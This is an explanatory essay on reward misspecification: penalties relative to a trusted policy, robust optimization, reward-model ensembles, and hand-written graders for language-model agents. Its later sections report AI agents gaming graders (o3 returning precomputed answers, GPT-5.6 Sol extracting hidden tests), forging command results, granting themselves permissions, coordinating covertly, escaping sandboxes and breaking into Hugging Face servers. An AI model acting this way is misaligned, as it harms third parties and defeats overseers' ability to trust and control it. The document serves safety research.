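The trusted policy has occupancy measure ν and the new policy has μ. Subtracting each reward's average under the trusted policy and dividing by its standard deviation there gives z̃ for the designed reward and z for the true one. Under the trusted policy, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The new policy's gain, in standard deviations, is the average under μ of z̃ for the designed reward and of z for the true one.

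Now split off the part of the designed reward that doesn't follow the true one, e = z̃ − ρz. Under the trusted policy, e averages 0 and has a variance of 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². Under the new policy, its average is

Σ (μ − ν) e = Σ [√ν e] × [(μ − ν)/√ν].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factor's sum of squares times the square root of the second's. The first sum of squares is the variance, 1 − ρ². The second is the chi-squared divergence,

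χ² = Σ (μ − ν)²/ν,

which measures how far the new policy's occupancy has moved from the trusted one. So the designed gain minus ρ times the true gain is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), which rearranges to

true gain ≥ (designed gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the new policy's designed gain is 3 standard deviations. Applying the same inequality to z̃ alone shows that a designed gain of 3 requires a χ² of at least 9. At χ² = 9, the bound guarantees a true gain of 1.5. For the same designed gain, the guarantee falls as χ² grows and reaches 0 at χ² = 25.

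The guarantee is positive only if the designed gain exceeds √(1 − ρ²) times √χ², the largest gain possible at that distance from the trusted policy. With ρ = 0.8, the gain must exceed 60% of that maximum, and with ρ = 0.5, 87%. A policy that moves far from the trusted policy for only a modest gain gets no guarantee, nor does one that ever does something the trusted policy never does.

### Why the choice of divergence matters

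Developers who fine-tune language models already penalize departures from a starting policy, but they usually measure them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A robot's sensor might label lava as target.

| | Dirt | Target | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy's share of time | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| New policy's share of time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Designed reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |

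Under the trusted policy, the designed and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, because lava is so rare that they nearly always agree. The new policy raises the average designed reward from 0.4 to 0.8 but lowers the average true reward from 0.37 to −1.24. Its χ² divergence from the trusted policy is about 35.2, and its KL divergence is about 2.10.

The important difference between χ² and the KL divergence is how much they grow as a state becomes rarer under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy had spent a hundredth as much time on lava, lava's contribution to χ² would rise from 36 to 3,600, but its contribution to the KL divergence would rise only from about 2.5 to 5.2. The possible harm also rises steeply, because a reward can take a more extreme value in a rarer state without changing its variance much. In a state that takes up a millionth of the trusted policy's time, a reward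 with a standard deviation of 1 can be as low as about −1,000. A policy that spent 10% of its time there could lose 100 standard deviations of reward. The square root of χ² would also be 100, but the KL divergence would be only about 1.06.

It also matters whether the penalty compares occupancies or actions, because a small change in actions can cause a large change in occupancies. Suppose a robot on a ridge has a 1% chance at each step of turning into a ditch it can't leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends about half its discounted time in the ditch. If a new policy raises the chance to 2%, the ditch's share rises to 66%, although the robot's choice on the ridge changes in only one step out of a hundred. With a discount factor of 0.999 and chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, the ditch's share rises by about the same amount, but the change in the robot's choices is a tenth as large. Laidlaw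 and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalizing differences between action probabilities, by any of a broad family of measures, can't guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the trusted one.

For a language model that writes a single response to a prompt, the two comparisons are the same, because the response is its only action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to start to differ as developers train models over long conversations or with tools.

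### Testing the penalty

To use the bound, the researchers train the agent to maximize

designed return − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − ρ²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the designed reward under the trusted policy. Nobody can compute occupancies exactly in a large environment, so they train a second network to tell the new policy's steps from the trusted policy's. If both supply equal numbers of steps, the odds that a step came from the new policy equal the ratio μ/ν. Each step's reward then loses λ/√χ² times this ratio.

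In the example, the ratio for lava is 60 and the deduction is about 2.97, so the robot's reward for lava falls from 1 to about −2. The rewards for dirt and target barely change. The deduction depends only on how unusual the robot's time on lava is, so it would be just as large if Alice loved lava.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and blood-glucose simulators, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the glucose simulator, the designed reward mostly measured the cost of insulin and the true reward measured the patient's health, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. In the tomato grid, the robot also received designed reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

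| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the trusted policy in every environment. With a χ² penalty on occupancy, it did better than the trusted policy in every environment, while a KL penalty on actions brought no improvement in the glucose simulator and almost none in the epidemic one. Penalizing occupancies instead of actions helped more consistently than using χ² instead of KL. The best result in the epidemic simulator, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited.

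They also trained a language model on a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. The χ² penalty gave a slightly higher true reward than the usual KL penalty, 16.94 against 16.81, and was more consistent. In one of the five runs with the KL penalty, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in only 12% of comparisons.

These results use the best penalty size for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. In the traffic simulator, halving the best χ² penalty made the results vary widely between runs, and quartering it lowered the median to −54. A designer without access to the true reward couldn't choose the penalty size this way. The formula for λ gives a starting point, but it needs a value for ρ.

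### Planning for the worst reward with a given correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound holds for every true reward with the assumed correlation, but it is looser than necessary. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) work out the exact worst case and train the agent to do as well as possible in it.

The calculation has a geometric interpretation. Measured in standard deviations, any candidate true reward is ρ times the designed reward plus a remainder of length √(1 − ρ²), which can point in any direction unrelated to the designed reward. The new policy's shift in occupancy has a squared length of χ². If g is the designed gain, g² of this lies along the designed reward, which leaves χ² − g² for everything else. The worst remainder points directly against that part of the shift, so the true gain is at least

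ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

With ρ = 0.8 and g = 3, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 35.2 | −0.70 | −0.67 |

Both columns reach 0 at the same point, and algebra shows that they always do. The two methods therefore identify the same policies as guaranteed improvements over the trusted one. The robust method can still rank those policies differently, because it scores a policy higher when its shift goes mostly toward the designed reward.

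In the lava example, only two rewards have the same average, spread and correlation with the designed reward as the true one. One is the true reward itself, with lava at −2.4, and the other puts lava at about +4.2. The planner assumes the true reward because the new policy spends so much time on lava. The exact formula gives a loss of 2.87 standard deviations, which is the robot's actual loss, while the older bound allows a loss of up to 3.4.

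Liu and colleagues compared the methods in the same five settings. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. Their policies had an advantage on worst-case reward because they were trained on it. For a fairer test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 true rewards at random for each of several correlations in the traffic and epidemic simulators. The robust policy had a higher average and less variation across a wide range of correlations, including ones it had not trained for.

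Liu and colleagues also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' agents still visited places the trusted policy never goes. In theory the penalty there is unlimited, but the network that estimates μ/ν had been trained too little to detect these visits. Training it longer greatly reduced them. The proven limit on the network's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the limit takes 16 times as much data. Liu and colleagues left trajectories that reached such places out of their worst-case evaluation and reported separately how much time the agents spent there, so the worst-case figures omit the steps where the reward is least informative.

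A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It reports the weights under which the current policy would do worst, so the designer can see where to look for a mistake. This version did best when the true reward used only the known features, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward also depended on others.

Both methods need a value for ρ, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to select it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If ρ is set too high, the guarantee is false. For a policy with g = 3 and χ² = 16, a designer who assumes a correlation of 0.8 expects a true gain of at least 0.81, but if the true correlation is 0.5, the policy could lose 0.79.

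Alice could measure ρ by scoring a sample of the trusted policy's steps herself and comparing her scores with the formula's. If she scores 100 independent steps in the lava example, there is a 37% chance that none is on lava. Because the rewards agree on dirt and target, she would then measure a correlation of 1, and the penalty would vanish. She would do better to deliberately include the trusted policy's rare steps in her sample and weight them by how often they occur.

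### Disagreement among reward models

Another way to estimate reward uncertainty is to build several rewards and see where they disagree. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues replaced a single reward model with an ensemble and combined its members' scores conservatively (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). This substantially reduced the damage from optimizing too hard, especially when some of the training labels were wrong.

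Two simple conservative rules are taking the lowest score in the ensemble and subtracting a multiple of the scores' spread from their average. In this invented example, five reward models score three answers to a question.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 7, 7, 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Garbled | 12, 3, 14, 4, 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Padded with repetition | 9, 9, 9, 10, 8 | 9 | 8 |

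Using the lowest score correctly ranks the garbled answer below the short one, while using the average does not. But every model overrates the padded answer, so it ranks first under either rule.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors of the second kind in practice. They used human preferences, whereas Coste and colleagues had used synthetic labels, and they examined several real exploits that ensembles failed to prevent. They also compared ensembles that varied only the random seed for the final training on preferences with ensembles that varied the seed for pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns from general text. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds held up better under optimization, but their members still shared some failures.

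Averaging more models does little to remove the errors they share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.84, and averaging fifty reduces it only to 0.804. The models' disagreement has a variance of about 0.2, so a penalty based on it would reflect about a fifth of the error variance.

Later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two methods: some researchers share one network among all members and vary only the final layer, while others give each member a small set of extra weights, which works better against exploits. A third approach averages the weights of several models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that with extra weights or averaged weights, the models differ only in their final training. Sharing the pretrained network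 saves computation, but many of the models' common errors come from that network.

The 2026 evidence is also mixed. Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their language-model test, but it improved only slightly on the trusted policy's true reward, and its worst-case reward was lower than their own method's. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an older result that casts doubt on whether disagreement within an ensemble shows what its models haven't learned. In 2022, Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which examples people should label next, and it worked no better than choosing at random.

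The equivalent of an ensemble for a hand-written reward is a set of rewards written by different people. If five engineers write rewards for Alice's robot and none thinks of lava, all five give it a weight of 0, so their rewards don't differ there. The rewards would differ only where the engineers made different choices, such as which of the two terrain sensors to rely on. With the values used earlier, lava would score 10 on one sensor and −3 on the other, and a planner that used the lower score would keep the robot off it. Sampling from the inverse reward design posterior covers more cases, because some samples penalize lava even if no engineer would have thought to.

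### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an idealized agent that needs no estimate of ρ and no list of features. The agent has a set of hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any hypothesis in the set, and follows the policy for which this is highest. A larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent can also hand control to a mentor, such as a person or an existing safe program.

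Suppose the mentor has never driven over lava. Some hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen predicts that the first crossing will be a disaster, and if the set is large enough to include it, the agent won't cross. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The designer has to choose how complex these events can be, but doesn't need to define which ones are bad. The agent also eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

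They summarise the result as "pessimists respect precedent", and precedent includes bad behaviour. Once the mentor has crossed lava without a drop in reward, crossing has a precedent. The protection also seems to depend on the agent learning its reward from experience. An agent that knows Alice's formula knows that lava scores 0, so it could rule out any hypothesis in which lava itself earns a terrible score. Only hypotheses in which lava leads to something else that the formula penalizes, such as never reaching the target, would still deter it.

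Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm. Their agent is feasible to compute only when the set of possible hypotheses is very simple, and they offer it as a model for approximations. But their result doesn't assume that the environment has a limited number of states or that the agent can see the full state, so in principle it applies beyond toy problems.

### Choosing the trusted policy

All of these guarantees compare the agent with something people already accept, so they are only as useful as that baseline is good. A guarantee of doing no worse than a careless driver is of little use. Laidlaw and colleagues' trusted policies mostly imitated existing controllers, such as a standard model of human driving, a conventional insulin controller and a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies for the epidemic. The researchers also prove that if the trusted policy is close to optimal,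 a policy with a positive guarantee is too.

A trusted policy broad enough to give the agent much room to improve is hard to trust. Liu and colleagues' feature-based method needs a trusted policy varied enough to exercise all the features, and they suggest policies that explore or experts who show a range of behaviour. But exploration can make bad behaviour look normal. In the lava example, if the trusted policy spent 10% of its time on lava, 55% on dirt and 35% at the target, the new policy's χ² would fall from 35.2 to 2.8. The correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.13, because the two rewards disagree about lava. If Alice kept using 0.8, the bound would imply a loss of at most 0.4 standard deviations, when the real loss would be 1.4.

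The trusted policy also has to act in the deployment environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained and tested each agent in a single simulator, so their results concern unusual behaviour in a familiar setting. If Alice's robot moves to a map with lava, the penalty depends on how the trusted policy behaves on that map. A person who drives the robot on the new map will avoid the lava, and the penalty will then keep the robot off it. A program that copies the driving from the old maps might go straight across, and crossing lava would then count as trusted behaviour. A trusted policy is therefore most useful in a new environment when it comes from someone who knows what Alice wants and can see what has changed.

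Pessimism means giving up good behaviour that nobody has tried, because the bound can't certify an improvement that requires doing something the trusted policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy uses only trusted states and actions, but the bound still doesn't guarantee that any policy is an improvement. In their experiments with traffic and glucose simulators, the χ² penalty on occupancy achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator it achieved 11%, perhaps because the best strategies there look little like what governments have done.

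A designer can recover some of this by widening the trusted policy in stages. People review what the improved agent does, accept or reject it, and use the accepted behaviour as the reference for the next round. Liu and colleagues' method takes a fixed trusted policy and a fixed ρ, but they suggest using its worst-case weights to decide what people should review next. Each round would need a new estimate of ρ, because the designed reward may fit the new behaviour less well than the old.

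## Hand-written graders for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents also write rewards by hand. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model can run commands, edit files and sometimes use the internet. To find out whether the agent has done a task, developers run a grader, a script that checks a few results, such as whether some code passes its tests, and turns them into a score. In training, the score is the reward. In an evaluation, the score isn't used to update the model, but it still affects what the developers conclude about it.

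Suppose Alice runs an online shop that charges $5 for shipping on every order. She asks an agent to change the code so that orders of $50 or more ship free, and she writes a grader with three tests. The tests check that shipping costs $5 on a $20 order and nothing on orders of $50 and $80. The grader gives 1 point if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent leaves behind | Tests passed | Score | What Alice would think |
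|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of $50 or more ship free | 3 | 1 | This is what she asked for |
| Only orders of exactly $50 or $80 ship free | 3 | 1 | Wrong for thousands of possible orders |
| The right rule, but the order history is gone | 3 | 1 | Far worse than no change |
| The right rule, copied from another shop's private server | 3 | 1 | She may have to call a lawyer |
| The old code, with the tests rewritten to pass | 3 | 1 | Nothing fixed, and the tests are now useless |
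| The right rule, but the code returns "free" instead of 0 | 1 | 0 | Nearly right |
| The old code and a note that the agent couldn't do it | 1 | 0 | Harmless |

Both the best outcome in the table and the worst ones score 1. If the tests are intact, Alice can learn about three prices from a score of 1, but nothing about the order history, because it doesn't affect the score. Wahi points out that a test suite checks only some of the requirements in a specification, and few specifications cover everything an agent with a command line can change.

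More tests help with some of these outcomes. There are 10,000 possible order totals from one cent to $100, and the version that ships only $50 and $80 orders free gets 4,999 of them wrong. One extra test at a random price therefore has a 50% chance of catching it, and ten have a 99.9% chance. But price tests would never reveal the missing order history, just as dirt paths would never have revealed a wrong weight on lava.

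Alice doesn't have to list everything the agent could damage if she can work out which damage would raise the score. Marklund and colleagues consider a full list prohibitive for a coding agent. Deleting the order history would help the agent only in odd circumstances, such as a full disk. Breaking into another shop's server would help if the agent couldn't write the rule itself, which is unlikely for a change this simple. But the harder the task, the more an agent can gain from methods the grader doesn't check for.

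### Gaming a scorer in a familiar setting

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes how OpenAI's model o3 got high scores without doing the work. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program found and returned the answer the scorer had already computed, and it disabled a step needed for accurate timing. The program did well on both measurements, but neither reflected how fast it could compute the answer.

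METR found behaviour like this in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually appeared in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which METR suggests as one explanation. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

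These figures are probably too low. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores. That doesn't work when a score can't exceed 1, so for HCAST it had another model review the transcripts. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs from an older model, both found the same two cases, the transcript review found two more, and the high-score check found one more. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, the total is higher.

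Telling o3 to use only intended methods made little difference. METR ran one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of several prompts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 gamed the scorer in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only those methods the task's designer likely intended. The difference of three runs could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the instruction helped. In another test, METR showed o3 its own plan for the graphics-chip task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" all ten times. So o3 had information that the scorer lacked, but it still acted to raise its score.

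o3 earned no reward from METR's scores. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that similar shortcuts earned reward during training and that the habit carried over to similar-looking tasks. A faulty grader in one company's training runs can therefore lower the quality of everyone else's evaluations.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments without internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

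METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, reached credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

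According to the published description of ExploitGym, an agent succeeds only if it submits the right flag and obtained that flag through the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, which would have earned them a full score.

But the agents had read the published description, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the second check was in place. Many therefore kept working on ways to make their flags look legitimate or to find out how the grader worked. METR used an AI model to classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the grader and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records, though METR had no time to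 check the classifications closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that all this work brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

This complicates treating a grader as a designed reward. Alice's robot has the formula it maximizes, but the ExploitGym agents couldn't see theirs and acted on a guess. Their guess was stricter than the actual formula, so the damage came from optimizing a grader that OpenAI never ran.

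Adding the second check wouldn't have closed the gap either. The score would have measured skill better, but the grader still wouldn't have penalized a break-in at another company unless it also looked for one. Agents could also have raised their scores by faking a legitimate solution. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which agents had altered the recorded results of their own commands, mostly in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Both could be right if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

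The independent account has limits too. METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and could not query the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

### Unforeseen situations and faulty tests

Some of these failures happened because the agents were in situations the grader's author hadn't anticipated, while others happened because the grader or the task was wrong even in the situation its author had in mind.

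| Failure | What the grader ignored | Had the designer foreseen the situation? |
|---|---|---|
| o3's fast program | Whether the program did the computation | Yes |
| Flags produced without solving the task | How the agent got the flag | Yes |
| Tasks with no solution | Whether the agent stopped or kept trying | Yes |
| Agents pooling their work | Who did the work | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Harm to another organization | No |

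A more careful author could have fixed the first three with the information available at the time. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, because it is hard to tell whether a given weakness can be exploited. After the incident, OpenAI checked and found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

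That figure doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack. Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard, which gives an agent much the same reason to look for another route. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and it had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow. A longer search turns up more overrated options, as it did for the robot that compared 200 unfamiliar states.

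The behaviour in the last two rows wasn't new to the model, although both rows look like cases of distribution shift. The model had trained while agents were already leaving one another messages and reaching the internet through the same internal service. OpenAI found that graders had sometimes rewarded such behaviour in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, using a tool that couldn't set one. It gave itself extra permissions, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

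The people who wrote the grader had therefore not foreseen a situation that was already familiar to the agents. A novelty detector calibrated on those training runs would have treated much of the July behaviour as normal. Some OpenAI staff also had earlier evidence of the problem. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, staff who responded to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of events, which is a fair description of the attack's scale but less fair of its parts, since staff had seen some of them before.

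This supports Wahi's argument that distance from familiar behaviour can't be the only source of a reward's errors. It also suggests repairing ordinary tests first. If a grader rewards the wrong thing in training, the agent has already learned the exploit when it meets new situations, so these repairs also reduce the risk in situations nobody has imagined.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

A restricted environment prevents the agent from causing bad outcomes, so it no longer matters that the grader ignores them. The July evaluation shows how one missed connection can defeat the restrictions. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. After an earlier break-in, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the route agents had used. Less than two days later, agents were back on the internet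 by another route.

OpenAI has since tightened its controls and arranged them in independent layers, so an agent would have to get past several. The number of agents matters as much as the strength of each layer. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, there is an 86% chance that at least one does. If the agents are truly separate, the damage is limited to the one or two that get through, but if they can exchange messages, one success is enough for all of them.

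Changing the instructions and the surrounding software may help more than it did with o3. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents attempted to compromise infrastructure less than 1% as often when they ran with the system prompt and software that its products use. The effect was much larger than METR saw in 2025, but the two tests differ in the model, the behaviour they counted and how much of the setup they changed. OpenAI had left those protections out in July to measure what the models could do without them, so an evaluator who adds them back is no longer measuring quite the same thing.

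Hidden checks are the usual defence against an agent that writes its answer to fit the tests. Alice could keep ten random prices on a separate machine and run them after the agent has finished. The separation is essential because an agent may try to find the checks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used intermediate submissions to get information about one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

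A third approach is to check how the agent got its result. OpenAI now runs monitors, models that read an agent's reasoning and actions and raise an alarm. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system using knowledge of what happened in July, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a kind of misbehaviour it hasn't seen.

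The reward could also include a penalty for every exploit the monitor catches. METR warned against this in 2025 because training would then favour exploits the monitor misses. METR preferred to use the monitor's detections to find and repair the fault in the scoring function. This is slower, but it removes the reward for exploiting that fault, even in cases the monitor would have missed.

### Declining to score

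A grader can also return no score when there is reason to doubt the result. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a drawback of this. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
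|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving runs out gave an interval whose top is almost 900 times its bottom, because it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. There were few such tasks to begin with; The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that five out of 228 were 16 hours or longer.

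Leaving out runs in which an agent cheated can also bias its measured success rate. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks of similar length, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the four runs are left out. Its true rate of honest success is between 40% and 80%, depending on how many of the four it could have solved without cheating. The 67% figure is right only if the agent would have solved those four about as often as the other six. If agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't do, it is too high.

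Counting a doubtful run as a failure is pessimistic in the sense used in offline reinforcement learning. This suits a customer who wants to know whether an agent can do a job reliably. It doesn't suit someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because a low estimate of ability makes the model look safer. METR used its evaluation partly to assess danger. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, not on any of the three estimates. OpenAI supplied those scores and reviewed the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

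An agent could also be allowed to decline a task. With a score of 1 for a flag and 0 for everything else, an agent on an impossible task loses nothing by trying ever more extreme routes, and OpenAI names the lack of a safe way to stop as one of the causes of the incident. If the grader gave 0.1 points for reporting that a task looks impossible, an agent that maximized its score would stop once its chance of getting the flag fell below 10%. But that chance includes getting the flag by cheating, so an agent with a fake flag that works half the time would still submit it. The option to stop therefore helps only if the other checks already make cheating unlikely to succeed. A larger reward for stopping would deter more cheating, but at 0.5 points the agent would also give up on legitimate tasks whenever its chance of solving them was below 50%.

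Evaluators could instead include a few tasks they know to be impossible. Any full score on one of these must come from a fault in the grader or an exploit, and evaluators can safely give credit to agents that stop and report the problem. But evaluators have to be sure the task is impossible, and for most of the 198 unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, the only evidence so far is that no OpenAI model has solved them.
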